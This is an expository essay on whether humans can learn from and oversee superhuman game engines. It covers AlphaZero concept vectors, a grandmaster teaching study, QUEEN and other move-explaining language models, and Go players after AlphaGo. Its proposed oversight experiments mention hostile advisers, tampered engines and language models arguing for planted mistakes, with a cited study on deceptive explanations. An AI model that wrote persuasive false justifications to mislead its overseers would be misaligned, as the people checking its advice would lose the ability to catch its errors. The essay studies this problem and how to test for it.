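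Probes can also find only concepts that somebody has already defined, and this limit matters more for teaching. The levelling-off suggested that the later layers were doing something the list of concepts did not cover. When McGrath and colleagues automatically broke those layers' activations into parts, they could not explain most of the parts. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, as well as find human knowledge in it.

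### Finding a concept vector

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing superfluous. It represents each concept as a vector *v*, a list with one weight for each activation in a layer of AlphaZero's network. A position's score for the concept is the sum of those activations, each multiplied by its weight.

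A static concept is one that is visible in a single position, such as having both bishops. To find its vector, the researchers collect activations *z*⁺ from positions that show the concept and *z*⁻ from positions that do not, and solve this problem:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ for every pair

The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the weights with any minus signs ignored. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the vector relies on few activations. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so in practice the first score has to exceed the second by some margin.

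Suppose a layer has only three activations and the margin is 1. Two positions with the concept give (5, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 3), and two without it give (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 2). The solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which scores the first two positions at 2.5 and the last two at 1.5. Only the first activation separates the two groups, so the other two activations get no weight. Schut and colleagues used two layers with 16,384 activations each.

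They used static concepts only to check that the method could recover known ideas. Nobody can sort positions by a concept that nobody has noticed, so for new ones they let AlphaZero's search do the sorting. From any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If the preferred line is better because it increases something, the vector for that something should score higher along it than along an inferior line:

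minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *t* counts the moves from the starting position, and *T* is the length of the line. This gives a dynamic concept, one that shows up over a sequence of moves. If the line's purpose is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy a single comparison, so the researchers added inferior lines that branch off the preferred one at later moves. They skipped pairs of lines with similar search values, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

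Schut and colleagues took their starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, choosing ones where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. If an idea separates two versions this strong, AlphaZero learned it late, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

Many of the resulting vectors describe known ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filter them. They first test whether another network can learn each concept. They gather positions that fit the vector, called prototypes, and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. The student network is an early version of AlphaZero that chooses the same best move as the finished version less than 20% of the time. The researchers train it to match the finished version's move probabilities on the training set, then count how often the two choose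 the same move on the test set.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a much stronger teacher might help. Students who learned from prototypes did considerably better. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

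The novelty filter tests whether a concept is missing from human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each collection they extracted basis vectors, which are building blocks for its activations, and tried to reconstruct the concept from *k* blocks of each kind. The novelty score is

error with human blocks − error with AlphaZero blocks

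A concept passed only if its score was positive for every *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters.

A positive score does not prove that the idea is unknown to people. Grandmasters may understand a plan but rarely play it because they cannot calculate it reliably. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, and that any description in words will make a new concept resemble old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for such concepts, and cite the grandmaster study as evidence that people can learn them.

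### Four grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on Lichess, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was world champion from 2000 to 2007, and Gukesh won the title in 2024, after the experiment. Hou is a former women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave is a former world blitz champion. Kramnik had worked on the study by McGrath and colleagues, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well.

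The experiment had three phases. First, each grandmaster tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions and some of its analysis. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly split between the first and third phases. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to infer them from the examples.

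*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that the players worked at home, with two hours for each test and one for the lesson. Players with twelve puzzles per test had about ten minutes for each. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a wrong answer. Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions; the often-quoted total of 36 to 48 puzzles counts the first set twice.

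| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the table is a poor guide to who learned best. After the lesson, the players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

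### Two puzzles

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook on h5 (Rxh5), and the grandmaster who commented on the position also chose that move. AlphaZero instead plays the queen to c1 (Qc1) and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to improve the defence, but AlphaZero's search found no other plan that kept White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

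In another puzzle, the position of one pawn decides whether a queen sacrifice works. A grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move, but AlphaZero plays it to g5 first. When Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, it retreats to e3, so the only difference is the position of Black's pawn. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but loses if the pawn is still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

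*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses this example to question how much the players learned about concepts. Strong players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful. They may have missed the move because they could not calculate its consequences as well as AlphaZero. That plausibly explains many of the mistakes before the lesson, but not the improvement afterwards, because nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. But the lesson may have made the players examine moves they would otherwise have dismissed.

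### What caused the improvement?

The improvement could be luck. With twelve puzzles in each test, a player whose ability has not changed could easily solve two or three more the second time. Across all four players, scores rose by 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. A rise that large would be unusual by chance, but the standard error treats every puzzle as independent, and the puzzles came in groups that shared a player and a concept.

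Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept and report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The changes were all in whole puzzles and added up to 11, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. Scores rose on eight of the ten concepts where they changed, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error would make it. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

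The lack of a control group is harder to address. By the final test, the grandmasters had practised the format and spent an hour studying solutions that often defied normal principles. They might have done better even on puzzles about different concepts, because they had learned to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues accept that this kind of priming is possible, but argue that elite players are less susceptible to it than weaker players because they routinely look for surprising ideas. That is reasonable, but these elite players had missed three-quarters of the surprising ideas in the first test, so they could still have improved a lot by looking harder.

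The researchers had already run the missing comparison on neural networks, training some students on a concept and others on random positions. A human version would give one group of players the prototypes and another group equally difficult AlphaZero positions that do not share a concept. The network result is also a reason for caution, because students trained on a concept's prototypes improved on random positions too, so good puzzles seem to teach some general chess skill.

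Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, show how the conclusions drawn from a chess lesson can depend on the control group. They taught two simple tactics to online workers, who practised with recommended moves. One group read a real reason for each move, such as that it attacked the king and rook at once. Another read an empty reason, such as that the move was the most advantageous. A third read no reasons. In a test without advice, average scores for speed and accuracy were 0.129 with real reasons, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. Real reasons were significantly better than empty ones, but not than none. The researchers excluded more than 40% of the test attempts from these averages because they were unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

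The three groups were about equally satisfied with the lessons, so satisfaction didn't show how much each group had learned. The grandmasters, who are far better judges of chess than the online workers, called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting", but people can admire an idea without being able to use it in a new position.

Differences between puzzles add more noise. Allocating puzzles to the tests at random prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each test, one set may easily be harder than the other. Giving half of the players the two sets in reverse order would deal with this. Schut and colleagues also mention that some concepts may be harder to teach than others, and that some players may have overthought the puzzles.

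### When AlphaZero supplies the answer key

A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster agreed with AlphaZero. This rule makes sense for testing whether people have learned AlphaZero's concepts, but it treats AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer. A different move may be just as good, and in some positions AlphaZero may be wrong. In the preprint, one grandmaster objects to AlphaZero's choice of g4, a move that leads to a draw.

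The move AlphaZero chooses may also be impractical for a person, as with other engines. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against itself, while people try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) likewise finds that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

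A current engine with plenty of time could mark the answers again, accepting any move that scores nearly as well as the best one. If the players still showed an improvement, they would have learned better chess; otherwise, they might have learned only to pick the same moves as AlphaZero.

### Normalised learning gain

The raw changes in the table are difficult to compare, because a player who starts at 0% can gain more points than one who starts at 38%. Education researchers often use the normalised gain instead:

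normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This measure is the learner's improvement as a share of the possible improvement. The second grandmaster went from 4 of 12 (0.33) to 7 of 12 (0.58), a gain of 0.25 out of a possible 0.67, so his share was 0.38. The shares for the first, third and fourth grandmasters were 0.42, 0.22 and 0.15.

This measure would be useful for comparing overseers who start at different levels, for instance to test whether club players learn as large a share of an engine's knowledge as grandmasters do. It works badly near the top of the scale. A learner who falls from 90% to 80% has a gain of −1, while one who falls from 20% to 10% has a gain of about −0.13. It is also at least as noisy as the scores used to calculate it. If the third grandmaster had solved one more puzzle in the final test, the gain would have been 0.33 instead of 0.22.

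### Predicting an engine and catching its errors

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest a similar way to test understanding. After a machine teaches someone a concept, the person tries to identify it in new examples, and the machine's own classifications serve as the answer key. In one of their examples, the person has to recognise an imaginary "superhuman chess concept 23" on new boards. This is a good test of whether someone understands the machine. But an overseer also needs to know when the machine is wrong, and a test can't measure that ability if it treats the machine's answers as correct.

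Suppose an engine finds the right move in 95 of 100 positions. A player who predicts all 100 of its moves gets a perfect score but catches none of its five errors. Another player predicts only 60 moves but objects to four of the five errors. The second player would be the more useful overseer, unless they also object to most of the good moves. A higher learning gain could even make oversight worse, if players who have repeatedly seen the engine proved right stop checking its advice.

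A player who can predict AlphaZero's usual moves might still notice when a hostile adviser attributes an untypical move to it, or when somebody has tampered with the program. But the engine's typical errors will look normal to anyone who has learned to imitate it. To catch those, the player needs knowledge of the position that does not come from the engine. That knowledge is hard to get when the engine is much stronger than the player, although the player can sometimes refute a line by calculating it to the end.

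### Later searches for concepts

More recent work uses other methods to find concepts and tests them more severely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes methods that break a network's activations into many simpler features at once, instead of solving a separate problem for each concept. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies sparse concept vectors to a different network and tests them on 240 positions from Chess960 (Fischer random chess), whereas Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. That network plays at 2750 in standard chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960. Some of its knowledge evidently depends on familiar positions, so a concept taken from such a network may mislead a player in unfamiliar ones.

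Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, explain an engine's moves without looking inside the engine. A language model proposes motifs, each a short program that returns true or false for any position, such as one that tests whether the player to move is ahead in material. The researchers keep a motif if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely duplicate another. They can then find motifs that tend to be true after the engine's best move and false after a weaker one, and turn them into a written explanation.

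Each motif is tested on 24 positions that the language model has not seen. Eight come after the best move and eight after the weaker one. The other eight, called "nearby negatives", start with the best move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, the rule that Black has a pawn on d6 correctly separated good positions from bad ones, but it was also true of a nearby negative, which showed that the pawn was a coincidence and not the reason for the advantage.

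Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3% on this test when it proposed motifs for each move directly, and 30% with motifs that had passed the selection process. Even 30% is lower than the average from tossing a coin for each position, which would be about 35%, although motifs do worse than coins partly because they tend to be right or wrong about a whole group of similar positions. Fifteen titled players compared the explanations, but nobody tested whether the motifs helped people play or judge moves better.

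### A test with planted errors

An experiment could measure whether a lesson improves oversight by testing how well players detect mistakes in recommended lines. The experimenter would randomly divide players into three groups. The first would study prototypes of a concept, the second would study unrelated AlphaZero positions for the same length of time, and the third would have no lesson. Before and after the lessons, all three groups would judge recommended lines in positions they had not seen. In half of the lines, the experimenter would replace a good move with a plausible mistake. Players would accept or reject each line, rate their confidence, and identify any move they objected to.

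AlphaZero is not public, but Leela could supply the concepts and the good lines. Stockfish could check the good moves and the mistakes, using a long search and requiring a large minimum difference in evaluation between them. As with hostile advice, the good and bad moves should look equally natural to a human player, and Maia can estimate how natural a move looks.

The best planted errors would misuse the concept the players have just studied. The queen sacrifice in the earlier puzzle works with Black's pawn on h6 but loses with the pawn on h7, so the experimenter could recommend it in both positions. Players who had learned why the sacrifice works would reject the second recommendation, while those who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen would accept both.

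The experimenter should subtract the share of good lines that a player rejects from the share of planted errors they reject. In this invented example, two players have the same scores before the lesson and the same learning gain:

| | Both players, before | Player A, after | Player B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's moves predicted | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Planted errors rejected | 60% | 40% | 70% |
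| Good lines rejected | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Difference between the two rejection rates | 10 points | 10 points | 30 points |

Both players have a normalised gain of 0.33 in predicting the engine, but only Player B has become a better overseer. Player A has become more trusting and now rejects fewer lines of both kinds, without getting better at telling them apart.

A player might spot planted errors because they look unlike Leela's usual play. The test should therefore include some of Leela's own errors, taken from positions where a newer or slower engine clearly refutes its choice. A player who catches the planted errors but misses Leela's own has learned to recognise Leela's style.

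Such a test would need far more judgements than the grandmasters made. Detecting an improvement of 20 points, like Player B's, at two standard errors takes about 100 good lines and 100 bad ones before the lesson, and as many again after it. At ten minutes each, these 400 judgements would take one person 67 hours, or ten people just under seven hours each. Comparing two groups with the same precision takes four times as many judgements in total. Few world champions have that much time, but ordinary grandmasters and masters would also be suitable, since they too are weaker than AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn the concepts, and a larger study could test this.

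## Language models that explain a chess engine's moves

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had to infer them from examples, because an engine gives moves, scores and variations but no reasons. Language models write fluent chess commentary but play far worse than engines, so they can make a well-written case for a bad move, which only does harm.

More chess data does not easily fix this, because game records contain the moves but rarely the reasoning behind them. Training by trial and error has not worked well either. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewarding correct moves teaches a model nothing unless it already finds some of them, and small language models almost never do. Recent projects therefore use an engine to analyze the chess and a language model to put the analysis into words.

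### How QUEEN reads the board

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a Princeton system that connects a Leela chess network to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. The Leela network has 15 layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. QUEEN connects the two models with cross-attention, which calculates which squares matter for the next word and mixes their numbers into the language model's own. Leela's layers feed the language model's layers in order, from early to late.

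At first these numbers mean nothing to the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could generate and check, in four stages:

1. Where do the pieces stand now?
2. Which moves, captures and checks are possible now?
3. Where would the pieces stand after a given sequence of one to eight moves?
4. Which moves, captures and checks would be possible then?

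Leela and SmolLM3 stayed fixed during training, so nearly all the learning took place in the connection between them. On new questions, the trained system was right more than 99.9% of the time about where pieces stand in the current position or a future one. It was right about possible moves 99.0% of the time for the current position and 96.1% of the time for a future one.

This system could answer questions but had not been trained on explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions, threw out the explanations that recommended illegal or clearly bad moves, and trained QUEEN on most of the remaining 8,600. The first version, rated 1782, wrote fluently but recommended many weak moves and some illegal ones.

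Novaknown's figure of 514 for QUEEN without its chess network comes from this early stage, so it should be compared with 1782, not the final rating. A version that kept the network but skipped the four stages of questions also got 514. The rating method seems to assign 514 to a system that loses all 32 of its test games.

### Merging explanations of later positions

The next step borrows from the way engines search. If *V* is the value of a position for the player to move, then

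*V*(position) = the highest value of −*V*(position after the move), over all available moves

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. If three moves lead to positions worth +0.3, −0.5 and +1.1 to the opponent, the second move is best and the original position is worth +0.5. Programs like AlphaZero improve by searching ahead in roughly this way and then training the network to give the improved answer without the search.

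Bhaskar and colleagues do the same with paragraphs. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves, then writes a separate explanation of the position after each one. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges these three texts into an explanation of the original position, including why two of the moves are worse. It is told not to add any chess analysis of its own. QUEEN then trains on the merged text so that its next version can write in one go what previously took several analyses.

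Stockfish, a much stronger engine, corrects QUEEN throughout this process, so QUEEN does not teach itself in the way AlphaZero did. If all three candidate moves are bad, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst of them. If QUEEN makes a mistake in one of the later positions, the process starts again from that position. The merged explanation becomes training material only if its main line improves on the original at the first point where they differ.

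Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents. If none of these games were drawn, the final rating would have a standard error of about 80 points. The drop in the fifth round may therefore be chance, but the overall rise is much too large to be chance.

The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol were not essential. In a second version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced them with template sentences built from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, using Maia to supply tempting mistakes and Stockfish to refute them. After three rounds this version was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage.

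### Is it still ahead of newer models?

Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the same scale, which comes from the chess website Lichess. The median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730 there. However, QUEEN played only against engines, and the chatbots had no chess network to help them. The Leela network alone has a rating of 2987, which gives it an expected score of 0.84 against QUEEN. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt", meaning the playing strength lost by putting an engine's knowledge into words.

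Newer chatbots do not seem to have caught up. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that includes models released in November 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models at 2243. That rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867, while GPT-6.2 Astra is not listed. The two scales agree fairly well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is rated 2178 on the leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol is rated only 1587 there. Small differences between the lists therefore mean little, but a lead of 450 points is probably real.

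### Scoring an explanation

Bhaskar and colleagues judged explanations on accuracy, substantiation and coherence. Accuracy is the strength of the recommended moves, which they measured by playing full games. Substantiation is the quality of the line of play that comes with the recommendation. They used Stockfish to check each line for mistakes, meaning moves that lower the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. Coherence concerns the prose, which GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 1 to 5 with access to Stockfish's analysis.

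| Measure | Marked by | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Game results | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| Tactical puzzles, first move sound | Stockfish | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Tactical puzzles, whole line sound | Stockfish | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary positions, first move sound | Stockfish | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary positions, whole line sound | Stockfish | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
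| Moves and variations discussed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| Chess ideas and motifs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Fluency | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

QUEEN's lead in puzzles almost disappears after the first move. When its first move is sound, the rest of the line is sound 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. This may be partly because QUEEN finds a sound first move in harder puzzles, where the rest of the line is also harder. Line length also matters, since a model that stops early has fewer chances to go wrong. Still, QUEEN seems better at finding a good move than at showing why it works.

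The scores for chess ideas support the same conclusion. QUEEN scored 2.76 on the judge's scale, where a 3 means that an explanation has serious errors about patterns and themes but still reaches the right verdict, and a 2 means that most of its ideas are false. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that when QUEEN invents a motif, the merging step can carry it into the next round's training data. Their abstract's claim that QUEEN approaches Sol in coherence holds for the variations but not for the ideas.

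Sol also graded its own explanations in this comparison, and it gave them the highest scores for ideas and fluency. No people rated the explanations. Errors are easy to find by hand, though. In one of the sample analyses, QUEEN recommends moving White's queen to c2 and describes a black knight on f8 as "on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The same analysis counts the bishop pair among Black's assets, although White also has both bishops.

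### True reasons and the engine's reasons

An explanation of an engine's move can be wrong about the position, for example by making a false claim about a knight. It can also describe the position accurately without reporting why the engine chose the move. Stockfish prefers a move because that move has the best score after a search of millions of positions. A full record of the search would be faithful but unreadable, and any shorter account is an interpretation.

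Tang and colleagues make this interpretation part of their method. Stockfish solves a puzzle, and Gemini 3 Flash receives the solution and hints about the puzzle's theme and difficulty. Gemini is instructed to write an analysis as if it had not seen the solution, without mentioning engine scores. The researchers train C1, a model with 4 billion parameters, on these analyses and then on new puzzles, rewarding it whenever it finds Stockfish's move.

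C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash without the hints. GPT-5 solved 76.7%, but wrote almost 70 times as much text per puzzle. C1's skill at puzzles did not transfer to whole games. It lost all 32 that it played in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues.

C1's training texts read as if a person were working out the move, although the move came from a search that worked quite differently. C1 writes its analysis before choosing a move, so the analysis may influence the choice. But the reward depends only on the move, so C1 gets the same reward for a correct move even if its reasons are false.

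Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and it chose Leela's move in only 46.2% of them. They took this as a sign that QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's choice and add a justification afterward. It also means that QUEEN is a poor interpreter of Leela, since it would be arguing for a different move in more than half of these positions. An experimenter could test whether QUEEN's reasons affect its choices by changing a claim halfway through the analysis and seeing whether the recommended move changes, but Bhaskar and colleagues report no such test.

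How much it matters whether an explanation gives the engine's actual reasons depends on what the overseer has to decide. A player deciding whether to play a move needs the facts about the position, regardless of why the engine chose the move. Someone who wants to predict the engine's behaviour elsewhere, or to find out whether it is hostile, needs its actual reasons. Concept vectors come closer to capturing those reasons, but they don't describe them in words.

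### Telling good advice from bad

For oversight, an explanation should above all help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Even a true explanation may fail to do this. A person can easily confirm that a move creates a fork, for example, but the fork alone does not make it a good move. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, as logical rules that suggest moves, and tried them on more than 325,000 positions from online games. The rule for moves that threaten a piece applied in 96% of the positions, so the fact that a move threatens a piece is little reason to play it. A version of Stockfish that looked only one move ahead scored the suggestions from all seven rules as worse, on average, than random legal moves.

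False statements are not necessarily a useful warning either. Suppose that 3% of QUEEN's recommendations are mistakes, and that a reader can spot a false statement in 60% of the explanations for mistakes and in 40% of those for good moves. A reader who rejected every recommendation after spotting a false statement in its explanation would reject about 22 good moves for each mistake. The reader needs explanations whose errors occur mostly when the move is bad. An experimenter could measure this by comparing the ideas score for QUEEN's sound recommendations with the score for its mistakes.

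### What happens when people read the reasons

Several studies have given chess players explanations or advice, but none seems to test this third quality. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) had 60 non-experts practise simple endgames over three days. One group had no help, another saw the best move, and a third also read reasons taken from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety. A fourth read these reasons plus simple facts that the evaluation left out, such as an available capture or a coming checkmate.

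In later games without help, the fourth group won significantly more often than the group that had seen only the best moves, but the group with only Stockfish's own reasons did not. People may have learned more from the plain facts about the position than from these reasons, even though the reasons were closest to what the engine had calculated. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this is weak. The method would not work on current versions of Stockfish, because they evaluate positions with a neural network.

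In both that study and the chess lessons by Shymanski and colleagues, the advice was always the engine's best move. During practice, participants in the lessons scored significantly higher with meaningless reasons than with none. When the advice is always right, even a meaningless reason can help if it makes people follow the advice more readily, but the same effect would do harm if the advice were bad.

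Other chess studies leave out explanations. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, had 100 people solve 30 puzzles each with help from an AI and tracked their confidence in the AI and in themselves. In an experiment described by INSEAD Knowledge, some of the roughly 300 players were shown the best move, while others were told only that the moment was important. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, let tournament players revise their assessment of a position after seeing a stronger or weaker adviser's answer. The weaker players lost more by sticking to their own opinion when the advice was good. An explanation might therefore help some players just by making them more willing to take advice.

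The best evidence on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice comes from outside chess, and it is mixed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) had people solve mazes with an AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. Highlighting the AI's path made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but only in the hardest mazes, presumably because following a highlighted path is much less work than solving a hard maze. A chess variation saves less work because it leaves out most of the opponent's replies.

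### The missing experiment

QUEEN makes a chess version of the maze study possible. Players would first choose a move, then see QUEEN's recommendation and decide whether to switch. Half of the recommendations would be sound and half would be QUEEN's own mistakes. About 3% of its moves in ordinary positions are mistakes, so it would have to analyse about 3,400 positions to supply a hundred mistakes. QUEEN would have no instructions to mislead, so it would generate explanations for these mistakes in the same way as for its sound moves.

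The experimenter would randomly divide the players into four groups. The first would see only the recommended move, the second the move with its line of play, the third the full explanation, and the fourth an empty reason of the same length as the full explanation. As in the test with planted errors, each group's result is a difference between two rates, the share of good moves that players accept minus the share of mistakes they accept. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups at two standard errors takes about 720 judgements in each group, or 2,880 for all four, slightly fewer than the 3,000 that Chong and colleagues collected.

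A fifth group could read explanations after a program had removed the false statements. The program could check many simple claims without an engine, because the rules of chess determine where each piece stands and what it attacks. This group would show whether QUEEN's invented motifs mislead readers or whether readers skip over them. A later version could add arguments written by a language model to defend the mistakes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

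Even this experiment would study a novice-expert gap. QUEEN plays blitz at about the level of a typical grandmaster, and a strong grandmaster with enough time could correct many of its mistakes. To study the gap between human experts and a superhuman system, the experimenter would have to let Stockfish choose the moves and have a weaker language model explain them to grandmasters. The explainer might misunderstand the same moves that puzzle the grandmasters. Because Stockfish makes so few mistakes, the experimenter would also have to plant most of the bad moves, and the explainer would have to argue for them without knowing which they were.

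## Go players after AlphaGo and the faults found in Go programs

Go professionals have had about nine years to learn from programs far stronger than they are, while the grandmasters had an hour with AlphaZero. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Free superhuman programs followed in 2017, and the strongest free program is now KataGo. The years since show how much experts learn from a superhuman system and whether much weaker players can find its errors.

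### Did the professionals get better?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. If the estimates were 51% and 54%, for example, the player had given up 3 percentage points. The less players gave up, the higher their score for decision quality. Shin and colleagues also looked for novel moves, ones that had not appeared in earlier games.

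The quality of Go players' decisions stayed flat for 66 years and then began to climb, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. The yearly median on Shin and colleagues' index of decision quality had stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2, but was above 0.7 by 2018. Novel moves had been worse on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they became more common and were associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

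There was no control group, because every professional could use the new programs. Still, a jump that follows 66 flat years and coincides with AlphaGo is hard to explain without them. It is less clear what the players learned, because, as in the grandmaster study, a program supplied the right answers, and a player who copied its moves from memory would score as well as one who understood them. A copied move would also count as novel the first time a person played it.

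### Understanding or memory?

Michelle Kim reports in MIT Technology Review's *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (2026) that professionals now routinely train by trying to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, "even when the machine's thinking remains mysterious to them". Lee told Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, AI Productivity's summary of Kim's article, adds that openings have converged across the profession.

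The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, reportedly spends more than ten hours a day with AI. His moves match its recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Either extensive memorisation or deep understanding could produce a high match rate.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data used by Shin and colleagues show only a minimal effect on human performance. TuesdayBornWhale found that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still follow memorised lines. After that, when players have left those lines and games are usually decided, play is no better than it was before AlphaGo.

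Shin and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from AI, and that the rest came from moves that differed from the program's choice. This is some evidence that players did more than memorise. But players may also have memorised moves that weren't the program's first choice, since the programs display several candidate moves with a score for each. And if players had understood the reasons behind the new openings, their play would probably have improved at least a little after move 60 too.

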